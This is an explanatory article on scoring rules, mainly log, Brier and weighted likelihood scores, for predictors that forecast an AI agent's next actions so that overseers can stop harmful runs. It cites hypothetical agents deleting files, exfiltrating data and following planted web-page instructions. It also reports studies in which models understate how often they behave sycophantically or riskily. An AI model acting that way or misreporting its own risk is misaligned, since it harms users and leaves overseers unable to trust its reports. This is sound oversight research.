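# How to score predictors that forecast the range of actions an AI agent might take

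## What the predictor forecasts and what a score rewards

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It runs commands, edits files, browses the web and sends messages, and it picks each step after reading the result of the last one. A predictor forecasts what such an agent will do next. It may be a second language model, a statistical model fitted to old logs, or the agent's own model answering questions about itself. Its main use is oversight, because someone who knows that a harmful step is likely can stop the run before the agent takes that step.

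An evaluator compares a predictor's forecasts with what the agent went on to do and reduces the comparison to a number, the score. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade probability forecasts in 1950. The old difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events is acute for agents, because the actions that overseers most want to hear about occur in perhaps one run in a hundred, or far fewer. Some common scores give full marks to a predictor that is not much use, either because it never mentions these actions and is almost always right, or because it always warns of them and so never misses one.

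It makes sense to forecast a range of actions rather than a single one because the same agent can act differently in the same situation. *Divergent Paths* (2026) measured this on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which an agent gathers evidence about a simulated patient and then commits to a diagnosis. For each agent, the experiment kept the evidence from each of 200 runs fixed and resampled the final diagnosis ten times. With the three main agents, only 40–61% of runs got the same grade on every draw. In 17–34% of runs, the diagnosis was right on more than a fifth but less than four-fifths of the draws, so even the best predictor could only give the odds of a correct diagnosis.

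### The forms a forecast takes

The fullest forecast lists the possible actions and gives each a probability. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied language-model agents on a circle that choose at each turn to advance, stay or move back. Running 17 agents for a hundred turns required 1,700 model calls, so they also fitted three surrogates that need little computation. Each surrogate turns the positions of the other agents into probabilities for the three actions. They scored the surrogates with the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action that happened. The surrogates did well enough on held-out situations composed by the experimenters, but only one of the three had training data that covered the situations agents reached by interacting.

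An agent with a command line has too many possible actions to list, and each action may be one tool call or a short series of steps, so the evaluator first has to group similar ones into clusters. Each cluster the agent might choose is a mode, and the most likely one is the main mode.

You can compare agents on such lists without running them if you have access to their models' probabilities for given text. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) give a model the recorded history of a run up to some step and read off the probability it assigns to the recorded next action. They repeat this over a fixed set of runs to get a long list of log-probabilities. Subtracting the model's average from each one gives the model's coordinates on a "map". Distance on the map should track the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two agents, which is the average, over runs of the first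 agent, of the log of the ratio of the first agent's probability for the run to the second's. For eight models, they also measured the divergence directly by running every model and scoring every run with every other model. Across the 28 pairs, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.95 with map distance.

They then placed 100 open-weight models on a map made from 500 runs in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Given the results of the other 99 models, a model's coordinates predicted its success rate on fresh ALFWorld tasks with a correlation of 0.88, against 0.63 for a prediction from model size. Neighbours on the map also tended to take similar sequences of actions. But on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, size predicted success better than the coordinates alone (0.64 against at most 0.56). Two other limits matter more for oversight. Map distances overstated the measured divergence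 by a median factor of 7.5, so they show which agents resemble each other but not how closely. The method also covers only what the reference runs contain, so if no run includes a deletion, the map holds no direct information on how readily a model deletes things.

A predictor can also write out several continuations of a run. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model this way, sampling several summaries of where an agent's run is heading. The share of continuations that contain an action serves as an estimate of that action's probability.

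Other predictors return a set of guesses with no weights. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) use small models to guess an agent's next step so that the system can start on it early. Three copies guess in parallel, and a best-of-k count marks the step correct if any guess matches the agent's actual step. The system starts only read-only actions early, because a wrong guess at an irreversible one could do damage. Conformal prediction also returns a set, but one guaranteed to contain the true output with probability at least 1 − α (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). The guarantee holds if the calibration data and the new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

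A forecast can also be a single number. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent reports with each step its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole task will succeed. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a run will stay safe, which is one minus the probability of harm.

The remaining form of forecast is a rate over many conversations rather than a prediction about a single run. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's models.

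Models' own predictions of such rates were nearly uncorrelated with the measured rates (+0.04) in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which covered twelve model configurations and nine behavioural tests. In the sycophancy test, for example, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each exam subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the overall correlation to +0.24, but asking for the same prediction about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well (+0.28, a difference within the noise). The average measured behaviour of the other models, which requires no questions to the model at all, reached +0.53. The three frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of the smaller models, though the uncertainty leaves room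 for a small gain.

Self-reports also underestimated measured rates, by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, which tests agents for risky conduct. Where a high rate means harm, asking about "you" rather than about a generic agent lowered the answer by 0.15. A model's claim that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence of how it will act, and it is biased toward understating risk, the error an overseer should worry about most.

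Correlation alone would have missed that bias, which is why Blandfort and Pawar report the bias separately. A predictor that divides every true rate by 100 still has a correlation of exactly 1 with the truth. Measures of rank order miss such errors too. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, train a model to read one reasoning run and forecast how likely the same answer is on a rerun, and their main comparison uses rank correlation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer one degree of belief from some of a model's 16 answers and use it to predict the rest. Their ranking measure is between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models, and they add a second measure that depends on the size of the errors. A ranking is enough to decide which runs to inspect first, but it doesn't show whether the runs at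 the top carry a 30% risk or a 0.3% risk.

### Four predictors of one agent

A small example with four predictors shows how the scores differ. An agent is partway through a routine job, and its next action falls into one of four modes. It finishes the task with probability 0.90, asks the user a question with probability 0.09, deletes unrelated files with probability 0.008, and sends data to a stranger with probability 0.002. Before scoring, the evaluator designates the last two modes as the harmful set.

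| Predictor | Finish | Ask | Delete | Send out | Total for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (the true values) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Complacent | 0.909 | 0.0909 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Alarmist | 0.452 | 0.045 | 0.402 | 0.101 | 0.503 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The names are only labels for the forecasts. The first three all make finishing about ten times as likely as asking, and deleting about four times as likely as sending data out, but they differ in the total probability they assign to harm. Over 10,000 such runs, the agent will cause harm in about 100. The complacent forecast implies harm in one run, and the alarmist forecast implies harm in about 5,030.

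### Why a proper score makes honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a penalty, so lower scores are better. Because the outcome is uncertain, a forecaster has to care about the expected penalty, which is the sum of the penalties for each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. L(p, q) is the expected penalty when the true distribution is p and the forecast is q. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) calls a rule proper if L(p, q) is at least L(p, p) for every p and q. The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when q equals p.

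Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes p but reports some other q expects a loss of L(p, q), which is never less than L(p, p). Misreporting therefore can't lower the expected loss, and under a strictly proper rule it always raises it.

The single probability of harm shows how this works. Let p be the true probability and q the forecast. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s. Counting just the term for harm, the penalty is (1 − q)² if harm happens and q² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

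p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and the second does not depend on the forecast. The log score gives an expected penalty of −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), whose slope in q is zero only at q = p. Under this score, a wrong forecast adds an expected penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the forecast. The behaviour maps also approximate a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

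Even a forecast of the true probabilities incurs some penalty, because the outcome is uncertain. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, recall the classical result that each strictly proper rule has a corresponding measure of this uncertainty. The measure is Shannon entropy for the log score and the p(1 − p) above for the Brier score on harm, which is 0.0099 when p is 0.01.

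Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of absolute error, which equals 1 − q if harm happens and q if it does not. Its expected value is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. In the running example, the honest forecast of 0.01 has an expected absolute error of 0.0198, while the complacent forecast of 0.0001 has 0.0101, and a forecast of 0 does better still. Ranking predictors by absolute error therefore rewards them for forecasting 0 whenever harm is less likely than not.

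Strict propriety guarantees that the honest predictor has the best expected score, but not by how much. Under the Brier score for harm, the honest predictor's expected score is 0.0099 and the complacent predictor's is 0.0100, a difference of about 0.0001, even though the complacent forecast is wrong by a factor of 100. The alarmist's expected score is 0.253.

### Calibration and sharpness

A predictor is calibrated if, among the actions to which it gives probability q, a fraction q happen. The complacent predictor is badly calibrated, because deletions to which it gives probability 0.00008 happen a hundred times as often as that. Calibration is easy to explain and worth checking, but it is not enough on its own.

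A predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it gives no information about the particular case. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 runs the agent has read a web page with planted instructions, and that harm follows in half of those runs and in none of the other 980. A predictor that forecasts a 1% chance of harm before every run is calibrated, because harm happens in 1% of all runs. A predictor that forecasts 50% for the 20 runs with planted instructions and zero for the rest is also calibrated, but only this one identifies which runs an overseer should stop.

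A proper score separates these two predictors. The constant forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0099, and the discerning one has 0.0050 (0.02 × 0.25). Foster and Hart show that under every proper rule, the average penalty in excess of a perfect forecast's is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far the forecasts lie from the frequencies that followed them. The refinement part measures how much outcomes still vary among cases that got the same forecast. Both predictors have a calibration part of zero, so their penalties differ only in the refinement part.

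Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecasting procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes, without any knowledge of what it forecasts. This is a reason to be wary of using calibration as the only test. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that good calibration at each step of an agent's run does not guarantee good calibration over the whole run, because the steps depend on one another.

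Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. It counts in a predictor's favour only if the forecasts are calibrated. In the mixed batch, forecasts of 0.5 and zero are sharper than a constant 0.01, and the extra sharpness is justified. In the running example, the complacent forecast is sharper than the honest one, but it is wrong.

### Why accuracy rewards the main mode

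The most familiar score is top-choice accuracy, which measures how often the agent takes the action with the highest forecast probability. The honest, complacent and alarmist predictors all give finishing the task the highest probability, and the agent finishes 90% of the time, so all three score 90%. More data would not separate them, because they make the same guess on every run. All three are wrong on the runs that end in harm. The flat predictor, with its ties broken at random, is right 25% of the time.

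Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because the only part of a forecast it uses is the most likely action. The honest forecast achieves the best possible accuracy, but so does every other forecast with the same top action. A predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't change if it learns or forgets how to tell a 1% risk of deletion from a 0.01% risk. A harmful action affects the score only when it is the most likely action or when the predictor wrongly ranks it first.

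The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the actions. The alarmist gives harm a total probability of 0.503 but splits it across two actions, so finishing still leads with 0.452. If the evaluator merges the four actions into "harm" and "no harm", the alarmist's top choice becomes harm and its accuracy drops from 90% to 1%, even though its underlying probabilities are the same. Real tool calls raise the same issue. *SPORK* (2026) probed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at the start of its reasoning to predict its next tool call. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, the predicted tool name was right 98.3% of the time and the exact arguments 7.6% of the time. The tool name alone may not show whether a call is harmful, because deleting a temporary file and deleting somebody's thesis may well be calls to the same tool.

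Accuracy is still a reasonable score for most current next-action predictors, because their job is to save time. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) guesses an agent's next action with up to 55% accuracy and cuts waiting time by up to 20%. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains a small agent to guess its own next tool call, and raises the share of exact first guesses from 29.1% to 61.2%. In both cases a right guess saves a wait and a wrong one is discarded, so the probabilities the predictor gave to the actions it did not pick hardly matter, though they are the ones that matter to an overseer.

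The difference compounds over a long run. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a rule for how agents in a group choose between two positions. It takes the likelier position at every step when following one particular history, but draws each position at random with the fitted probability when checking whether the spread of simulated histories resembles the real one. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of a harmful action at each of 100 steps. About 63% of the randomly drawn histories will contain at least one harmful action, but the history made of the likeliest actions will contain none.

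## The view that the ordinary log score is enough

A strictly proper score ranks the honest predictor first, but real predictors are never exactly right. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that changing from one strictly proper score to another can change the ranking of imperfect models, so the evaluator still has to choose a score. Some statisticians and forecasters would use the log score for all outcomes, rare or common, with no extra weight on the harmful ones. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, regards it as the clear favourite and probably the only serious contender. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, asks only that every evaluation include it.

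With natural logarithms, the unit of the log score is the nat. An action forecast at 90% costs 0.105 nats when it happens, and one forecast at 1% costs 4.6. If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the forecast is qᵢ, the expected penalty exceeds that of the honest forecast by

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section.

The sum of a predictor's log penalties over a test is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record of actions, so the predictor with the lowest total gave the actual record the highest probability. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood and use it to compare models. Du explains that when scores are measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, an advantage of one bit means that, on average, a predictor put twice as much probability on the outcome as its rival did. *Who has the best probabilities?*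 (2025) relates log scores to *Kelly betting*, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. It shows that the growth rate of a Kelly bettor against even odds equals the difference between the two sides' log scores.

### The four predictors under two scores

The table gives the expected penalty for each of the four predictors in the running example, with all four modes kept separate. "Excess" is a predictor's expected penalty minus the honest predictor's.

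| Predictor | Log score (nats) | Excess | Brier score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.363 | 0 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Complacent | 0.399 | 0.036 | 0.182 | 0.00015 |
| Alarmist | 1.006 | 0.643 | 0.550 | 0.368 |
| Flat | 1.386 | 1.024 | 0.750 | 0.568 |

In the 1% of runs that end in harm, the complacent predictor's penalty exceeds the honest predictor's by log 100, or 4.6 nats. In every other run it is about 0.01 nats smaller. Averaged over all runs, it is 0.036 nats larger, which is 10% of the honest predictor's penalty. Under the Brier score, the excess is less than 0.1% of the honest predictor's penalty, and an evaluator who rounds to three decimals will report a tie.

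The contrast between the log and Brier scores grows as harm gets rarer. If the complacent predictor keeps understating the risk by a factor of 100, its excess log penalty shrinks in proportion to the probability of harm, while its excess Brier penalty shrinks with the square of that probability. When the true risk drops from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the excess log penalty falls by a factor of 100 and the excess Brier penalty by a factor of 10,000.

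Even so, the alarmist's excess log penalty is about 18 times the complacent predictor's, compared with about 2,500 times under the Brier score. The log score therefore does not by itself penalize missed harm more heavily than false alarms.

### Only the probability of what happened counts

The log score ignores how a predictor spread its probability over the actions that did not happen, a property statisticians call *locality*. The usual reference is Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states that a local score for more than two outcomes is proper only if it is the log score, apart from rescaling and added constants. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for differentiable scores, and McCutcheon shows that it holds without that condition.

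The differentiable case takes a few lines. Let the penalty be f(q), where q is the probability given to the action that happened. With three possible actions, the expected penalty is

p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(1 − q₁ − q₂).

If the score is proper, the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the truth, so its slopes in q₁ and q₂ are zero there. That gives p₁f′(p₁) = p₃f′(p₃) and p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃). Both equations must hold for all true probabilities, so x f′(x) must be constant, which means f(x) is a multiple of log x plus a constant.

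The argument fails with two outcomes, because the condition then links x only to 1 − x, and the Brier score also meets it. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer the log score when the forecast is a single probability of harm, though it matters when the predictor gives a probability to each of several modes.

The log score depends only on the probability a predictor gave to what happened, and an example from McCutcheon shows why someone might want that. A coin is tossed, and only if it lands tails is a die rolled, which may be loaded. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die, yet Amy gets a worse Brier score (0.140 against 0.135) because of her opinion about the die. The same thing happens with agents. Two predictors might both give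 finishing a probability of 0.90, while one puts 0.09 on asking and 0.01 on harm and the other puts 0.05 on each. Whenever the agent finishes, the second gets the better Brier score, 0.0150 against 0.0182, though the run didn't test how likely harm is compared with asking. Because the Brier score is proper, it makes up for this over many runs. But in a short test where the agent always finishes, the second predictor would score better for no good reason, whereas under the log score the two would tie.

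A forecaster can even give the actual outcome more probability than a rival did and still get a worse Brier score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, examined how much such reversals matter in practice. Students in a Stanford decision analysis course took a multiple-choice exam in which they gave a probability to each of four answers. Over five years and 1,030 students, the rank correlation between log scores and quadratic scores (the Brier score with its sign and origin changed) was between 0.906 and 0.999 on single questions and 0.991 on the whole exam. Averaging over many questions thus removes most of the disagreement. Bickel also reports an older stock-price experiment with 72 participants, in which the correlation fell as low as 0.768 in one session. None of these tasks involved rare events, where the two scores differ most.

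### Rare events and the quarrel over the Brier score

Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.01, one predictor says 0.001 and another says 0.019. Both miss by 0.009, so their excess Brier penalties are equal. Their excess log penalties are 0.0141 and 0.0026 nats, so the low forecast's penalty is more than five times the high one's. This is because the log score depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true probability, and the low forecast is off by a factor of ten, compared with less than two for the high one.

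When two forecasts are wrong by the same ratio, the log score penalizes the overstatement more. If the true probability is 0.01, a forecast of 0.1 has an excess loss of 0.071 nats, five times that of a forecast of 0.001. A forecast of 0.0001 scores about as badly as one of 0.063. Many overseers would much prefer the forecast of 0.063, because it would at least prompt them to look at the run.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should drop the Brier score and use the likelihood. He considers an event with a true probability of 0.1 and compares a forecast of 0 with a forecast of 0.25. The forecast of 0 gets the better Brier score, by 1/80 on average. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, while 0.25 is merely too high. The forecast of 0 also scores better when the true probability is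 1 in 1,000 and the other forecast is 1 in 400. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, state the general rule that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the log score from the requirements of additivity, locality and strict propriety. For forecasts of a single event, Benedetti shows that the Brier score is a second-order approximation to the log score. Benedetti says that most of the paper's results are old, and that it restates them because weather forecasters still resist them.

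Such an approximation is only accurate when the forecast is close to the true probability. When q is close to p, the excess log penalty is roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), which is the excess Brier penalty on harm times a factor that depends only on p. The complacent forecast is too far off for this formula, which gives 0.005 nats, about a seventh of the true figure. The factor is about 50 when the true probability is 0.01 and 2 when it is one half, so in a mixed batch of cases the Brier score gives small errors about rare events far less weight than the log score does.

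Jewson admits that the case rests on intuition, and it covers only users who cannot say in advance what decisions they will use the forecast to make. A defender of the Brier score can answer that 0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.25 is, and that some users care about the absolute distance. Serafini and colleagues similarly think the choice depends on the use. They think the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous. Both scores can be read as averages over the thresholds at which a user might act, but they weight those thresholds differently. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses the log score because it is sensitive to small probabilities and matches the loss that the networks minimise in training.

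Serafini and colleagues tested how well the log and Brier scores tell earthquake forecasts apart. They compared a true forecast of 0.001 with a rival forecast one third as large, over 10,000 map cells, and named a winner only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. The true forecast won 30% of the time under the log score and 21% under the Brier score, and almost all the remaining trials were undecided. The rates differed because the true forecast won under the log score when more than 11 cells had earthquakes, but under the Brier score only when more than 12 did. When the lower forecast was the true one, it won 15% of the time under both scores.

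The honest and complacent predictors show the same thing. The Brier score varies less from run to run, which offsets much of the difference between 10% and 0.1% in their penalties. Relative to that variation, the average gap in the probability of harm is only about 1.6 times as large under the log score, which is a real advantage but far from a hundredfold one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) adds a theoretical argument for the unweighted log score, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests.

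### Infinite penalties and probability floors

If a predictor gives an action zero probability and the agent takes it, the log penalty is infinite. One such run ranks the predictor last, however well it did on the others. Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved the first uniqueness result, thought this made the score unusable in practice, because a teacher can't give a student a mark of minus infinity.

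Supporters reply that the infinite penalty is deserved. McCutcheon notes that someone who truly gave an event zero probability would keep betting against it and losing without limit. A predictor can also avoid the infinite penalty by never assigning zero probability, since even a one-in-a-trillion forecast for an event that then happens has a penalty of only about 40 bits.

Many predictors do forecast a probability of zero, however, often because of rounding or a small sample. Evaluators tend to impose a floor, replacing any probability below some small ε with ε. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) also uses a small margin ε at each end of the probability scale. The choice of ε can decide the ranking. Suppose the true risk of harm is 1%, and one predictor forecasts 0% while another forecasts 10%. With a floor of one in 10,000, the first has an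 excess of 0.036 nats and beats the second, which has 0.071. With a floor of one in a million, the first has 0.082 and loses.

A floor can also make the score improper. Suppose the true risk of harm is 0.01% and the floor is 0.1%. If harm occurs, an honest forecast and a forecast of zero are both scored as 0.1%, but the forecast of zero can put slightly more probability on the harmless actions, so it scores better on average. It is cleaner for the evaluator to announce a minimum probability before the test and require each predictor to submit probabilities that meet it and sum to one. The log score is strictly proper for these forecasts as long as the true probabilities are above the minimum, but the evaluator cannot distinguish between risks below it.

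### Selten's charge of oversensitivity

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objects to more than the log score's infinite penalty when an outcome given zero probability occurs. Selten calls a score *hypersensitive* if the expected loss from reporting one distribution when another is true can be arbitrarily large even when the two are arbitrarily close in Euclidean distance. The log score is hypersensitive. Selten argues that there is seldom a good theoretical reason to set a tiny probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, and that this choice should not determine which of two theories scores better.

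McCutcheon replies that when an outcome space has a few large cells and a small exceptional one, such as a coin that might land on its edge, the choice matters little on average. For example, if the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ has an expected excess of about 0.0001 nats, far below the complacent predictor's 0.036. But this excess comes almost entirely from the rare runs in which the event occurs. If it occurs once in a test of 1,000 runs, it adds 0.0115 nats to the mean excess, which can easily exceed the gap between two good predictors. Selten's worry therefore matters in small tests, even if McCutcheon is right about the long run.

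Selten also wants a score to be *neutral*: the penalty for reporting q when p is true should equal the penalty for reporting p when q is true. Bickel recounts Selten's proof that only the quadratic score has this property. Under the log score, the penalty is 0.036 nats for forecasting a 0.01% risk when the truth is 1%, and 0.0095 nats for forecasting 1% when the truth is 0.01%. For oversight, this asymmetry seems more a merit than a fault, since the first mistake leaves people unprepared for a real danger and the second only makes them somewhat too careful.

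Friedman and Nau had a similar exchange earlier. Friedman argued that a score should reward forecasts for being close to the truth by some measure of distance, proved that the quadratic score does so, and conjectured that the log score does not. Nau replied that this requirement is hard to justify.

### Near misses

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old reports. One predictor had expected it to delete the folder next to it, and another had expected it to write a poem. The first predictor was closer, but the log score penalizes both equally if they gave the actual deletion the same probability.

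Du doubts that the distance-based scores in common use reliably reward closeness. Du's example is the continuous ranked probability score, which is popular for numerical forecasts. Under this score, a forecast with two separate humps and no probability between them does best when the outcome falls at the median, in the gap. Du also shows that converting two forecasts from wind speed to wind power can reverse their ranking under this score, although the conversion doesn't change the information they contain. Any such smooth conversion leaves the difference between their log scores unchanged.

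For agents, a simpler answer is to give credit for near misses when defining the modes. If deleting either folder counts as "deletes unrelated files", the first predictor gets its credit. The log score's excess penalty over all actions equals the excess over the groups plus the average excess within them, so merging modes can lower a predictor's excess but never raise it. When the evaluator merges the two harmful modes of the running example, the complacent predictor's excess stays at 0.036 and the alarmist's at 0.643, so the log score avoids the jumps that regrouping causes in accuracy. However, someone has to draw the group boundaries, and a miss just across a boundary still gets no credit.

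### Predictors that only produce samples

The log score needs a probability for the action that happened, and some predictors don't produce one. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* notes that knowing how much more likely one action is than another is not enough, because the probabilities must add up to one.

A language model can compute the probability of a recorded action's exact text, as the behaviour maps in the previous section do. But an agent can write the same deletion in dozens of ways, so the log score of one exact command also penalises the predictor for failing to guess the wording. The probability of the mode is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings, which is rarely practical to compute.

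The obvious substitute is the share of sampled continuations that contain the action. With 20 samples and a true risk of 1%, there is an 82% chance that no sample contains harm, which makes the estimate zero even if the predictor's distribution is exactly right. A standard correction adds one imaginary sample to each of the four modes. If neither of the two harmful modes was sampled, each gets 1/24, for a total of 8.3%. On the probability of harm alone, that forecast has an excess of 0.055 nats. With 20 samples and this correction, a predictor with perfect knowledge of the agent will therefore usually score worse than the complacent predictor.

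## The view that harmful actions should count for more

The ordinary log score penalises a predictor about equally for putting a 1% risk of harm at 6.3% and for putting it at 0.01%. An overseer who prefers the overestimate needs a different score. The obvious way is to multiply the penalty by a weight whenever the agent does something harmful. Amisano and Giacomini proposed a weighted log score of this kind in 2007 for people who care about one part of a distribution, such as large financial losses. In the running example, the evaluator could multiply the penalty by 100 when the agent deletes files or sends data out, and leave it unchanged when the agent finishes or asks.

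The resulting score is badly improper. The honest predictor, which reports the true probabilities, has an expected weighted penalty of 5.42, while the alarmist has 2.18. Even the flat predictor, whose forecast contains no information about the agent, beats the honest one with 2.76. The complacent predictor comes last with 10.01, so the weight penalizes the mistake it was meant to penalize, but it also rewards exaggeration.

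A short calculation shows why. Let wᵢ be the weight on action i, pᵢ its true probability and S(q, i) the penalty for forecast q when action i happens. Then the expected weighted penalty is

Σ wᵢ pᵢ S(q, i) = W Σ (wᵢ pᵢ / W) S(q, i), where W = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

The sum on the right is the ordinary expected penalty for a different agent whose true probabilities are wᵢpᵢ/W. If S is strictly proper, the sum is lowest when the forecast equals those probabilities, so the best report is proportional to the weight times the true probability. In the example, the products are 0.90, 0.09, 0.80 and 0.20. Dividing them by their total of 1.99 gives the alarmist's forecast, with harm at about 50%. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper in this way, so switching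 from the log score to the Brier score does not help.

A smaller weight still exaggerates the risk, but by less. With a weight of 10, the best report for a 1% risk is 9.2%. The exaggeration also depends on the true risk. With a weight of 100, the best report is 9.1% for a 0.1% risk and 92% for a 10% risk.

A test set can give harmful actions extra weight without anyone intending it. Suppose 1% of real runs lead to harm, but an evaluator builds a benchmark in which half the runs are harmful, to have enough examples. Relative to harmless runs, harmful runs then count 99 times as much as they would in a representative sample, and a predictor that has learned the real rate will score worse than one that predicts 50%.

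### Judging forecasters by their disasters

The most extreme weighting gives harmless runs no weight. People do this whenever they look back at an incident and ask who predicted it. If forecasters are evaluated only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, a problem that Lerch and colleagues call the *forecaster's dilemma*. They list headlines praising economists who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and criticizing weather services after storms. Their most serious case is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

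Their first simulation isolates the effect. In each round the computer draws a number μ at random and adds noise to get the outcome. Two thirds of the outcome's variance comes from the noise, so even someone who knows μ can predict only moderately well. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ and the spread of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows average penalties over all 10,000 rounds and over only the rounds in which the outcome exceeded 1.64, roughly the top 5%.

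| Forecaster | Absolute error, all rounds | Absolute error, top 5% | Log score, all rounds | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all rounds, but it scores best on the extreme outcomes, ahead of an unbiased forecaster with the same information. The same reversal occurs whether forecasters give single numbers, scored by absolute error, or full distributions, scored by the log score.

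The same thing happens in the agent example. If the evaluator looks only at runs that ended in harm, the average log penalty is 5.11 nats for the honest predictor and 1.19 for the alarmist. More data would not help the honest predictor. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, point out that when one forecast gives more probability than another to everything in the region of interest, its weighted log score is better on every observation there. In their example, a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution, scores better on every observation below about −2.5, even if the data come from the normal distribution.

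The dilemma weakens as outcomes become easier to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster ranked first even on the extreme outcomes. But if an agent's harmful actions were that predictable, there would be little need for a probability forecast.

### Conditional and censored likelihood

Diks and colleagues proposed two scores that concentrate on one region of outcomes and stay proper. Both were designed for numerical outcomes such as stock returns, but they apply directly to a list of actions. Let q(y) be the forecast probability of the action y that the agent took, and let h be the total forecast probability of the harmful set.

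- Conditional likelihood: the penalty is −log(q(y)/h) if y is harmful, and 0 otherwise.
- Censored likelihood: the penalty is −log q(y) if y is harmful, and −log(1 − h) otherwise.

The conditional score measures how well a predictor forecasts which harmful action the agent took, given that it took one. The censored score also measures how well it forecasts whether the agent did harm at all. It treats all harmless actions as one outcome, much as a statistician groups all measurements beyond the end of a scale. Here are the expected penalties for the four predictors, next to those from the improper score.

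| Predictor | Log score with harm × 100 | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.42 | 0.0050 | 0.061 |
| Complacent | 10.01 | 0.0050 | 0.097 |
| Alarmist | 2.18 | 0.0050 | 0.704 |
| Flat | 2.76 | 0.0069 | 0.700 |

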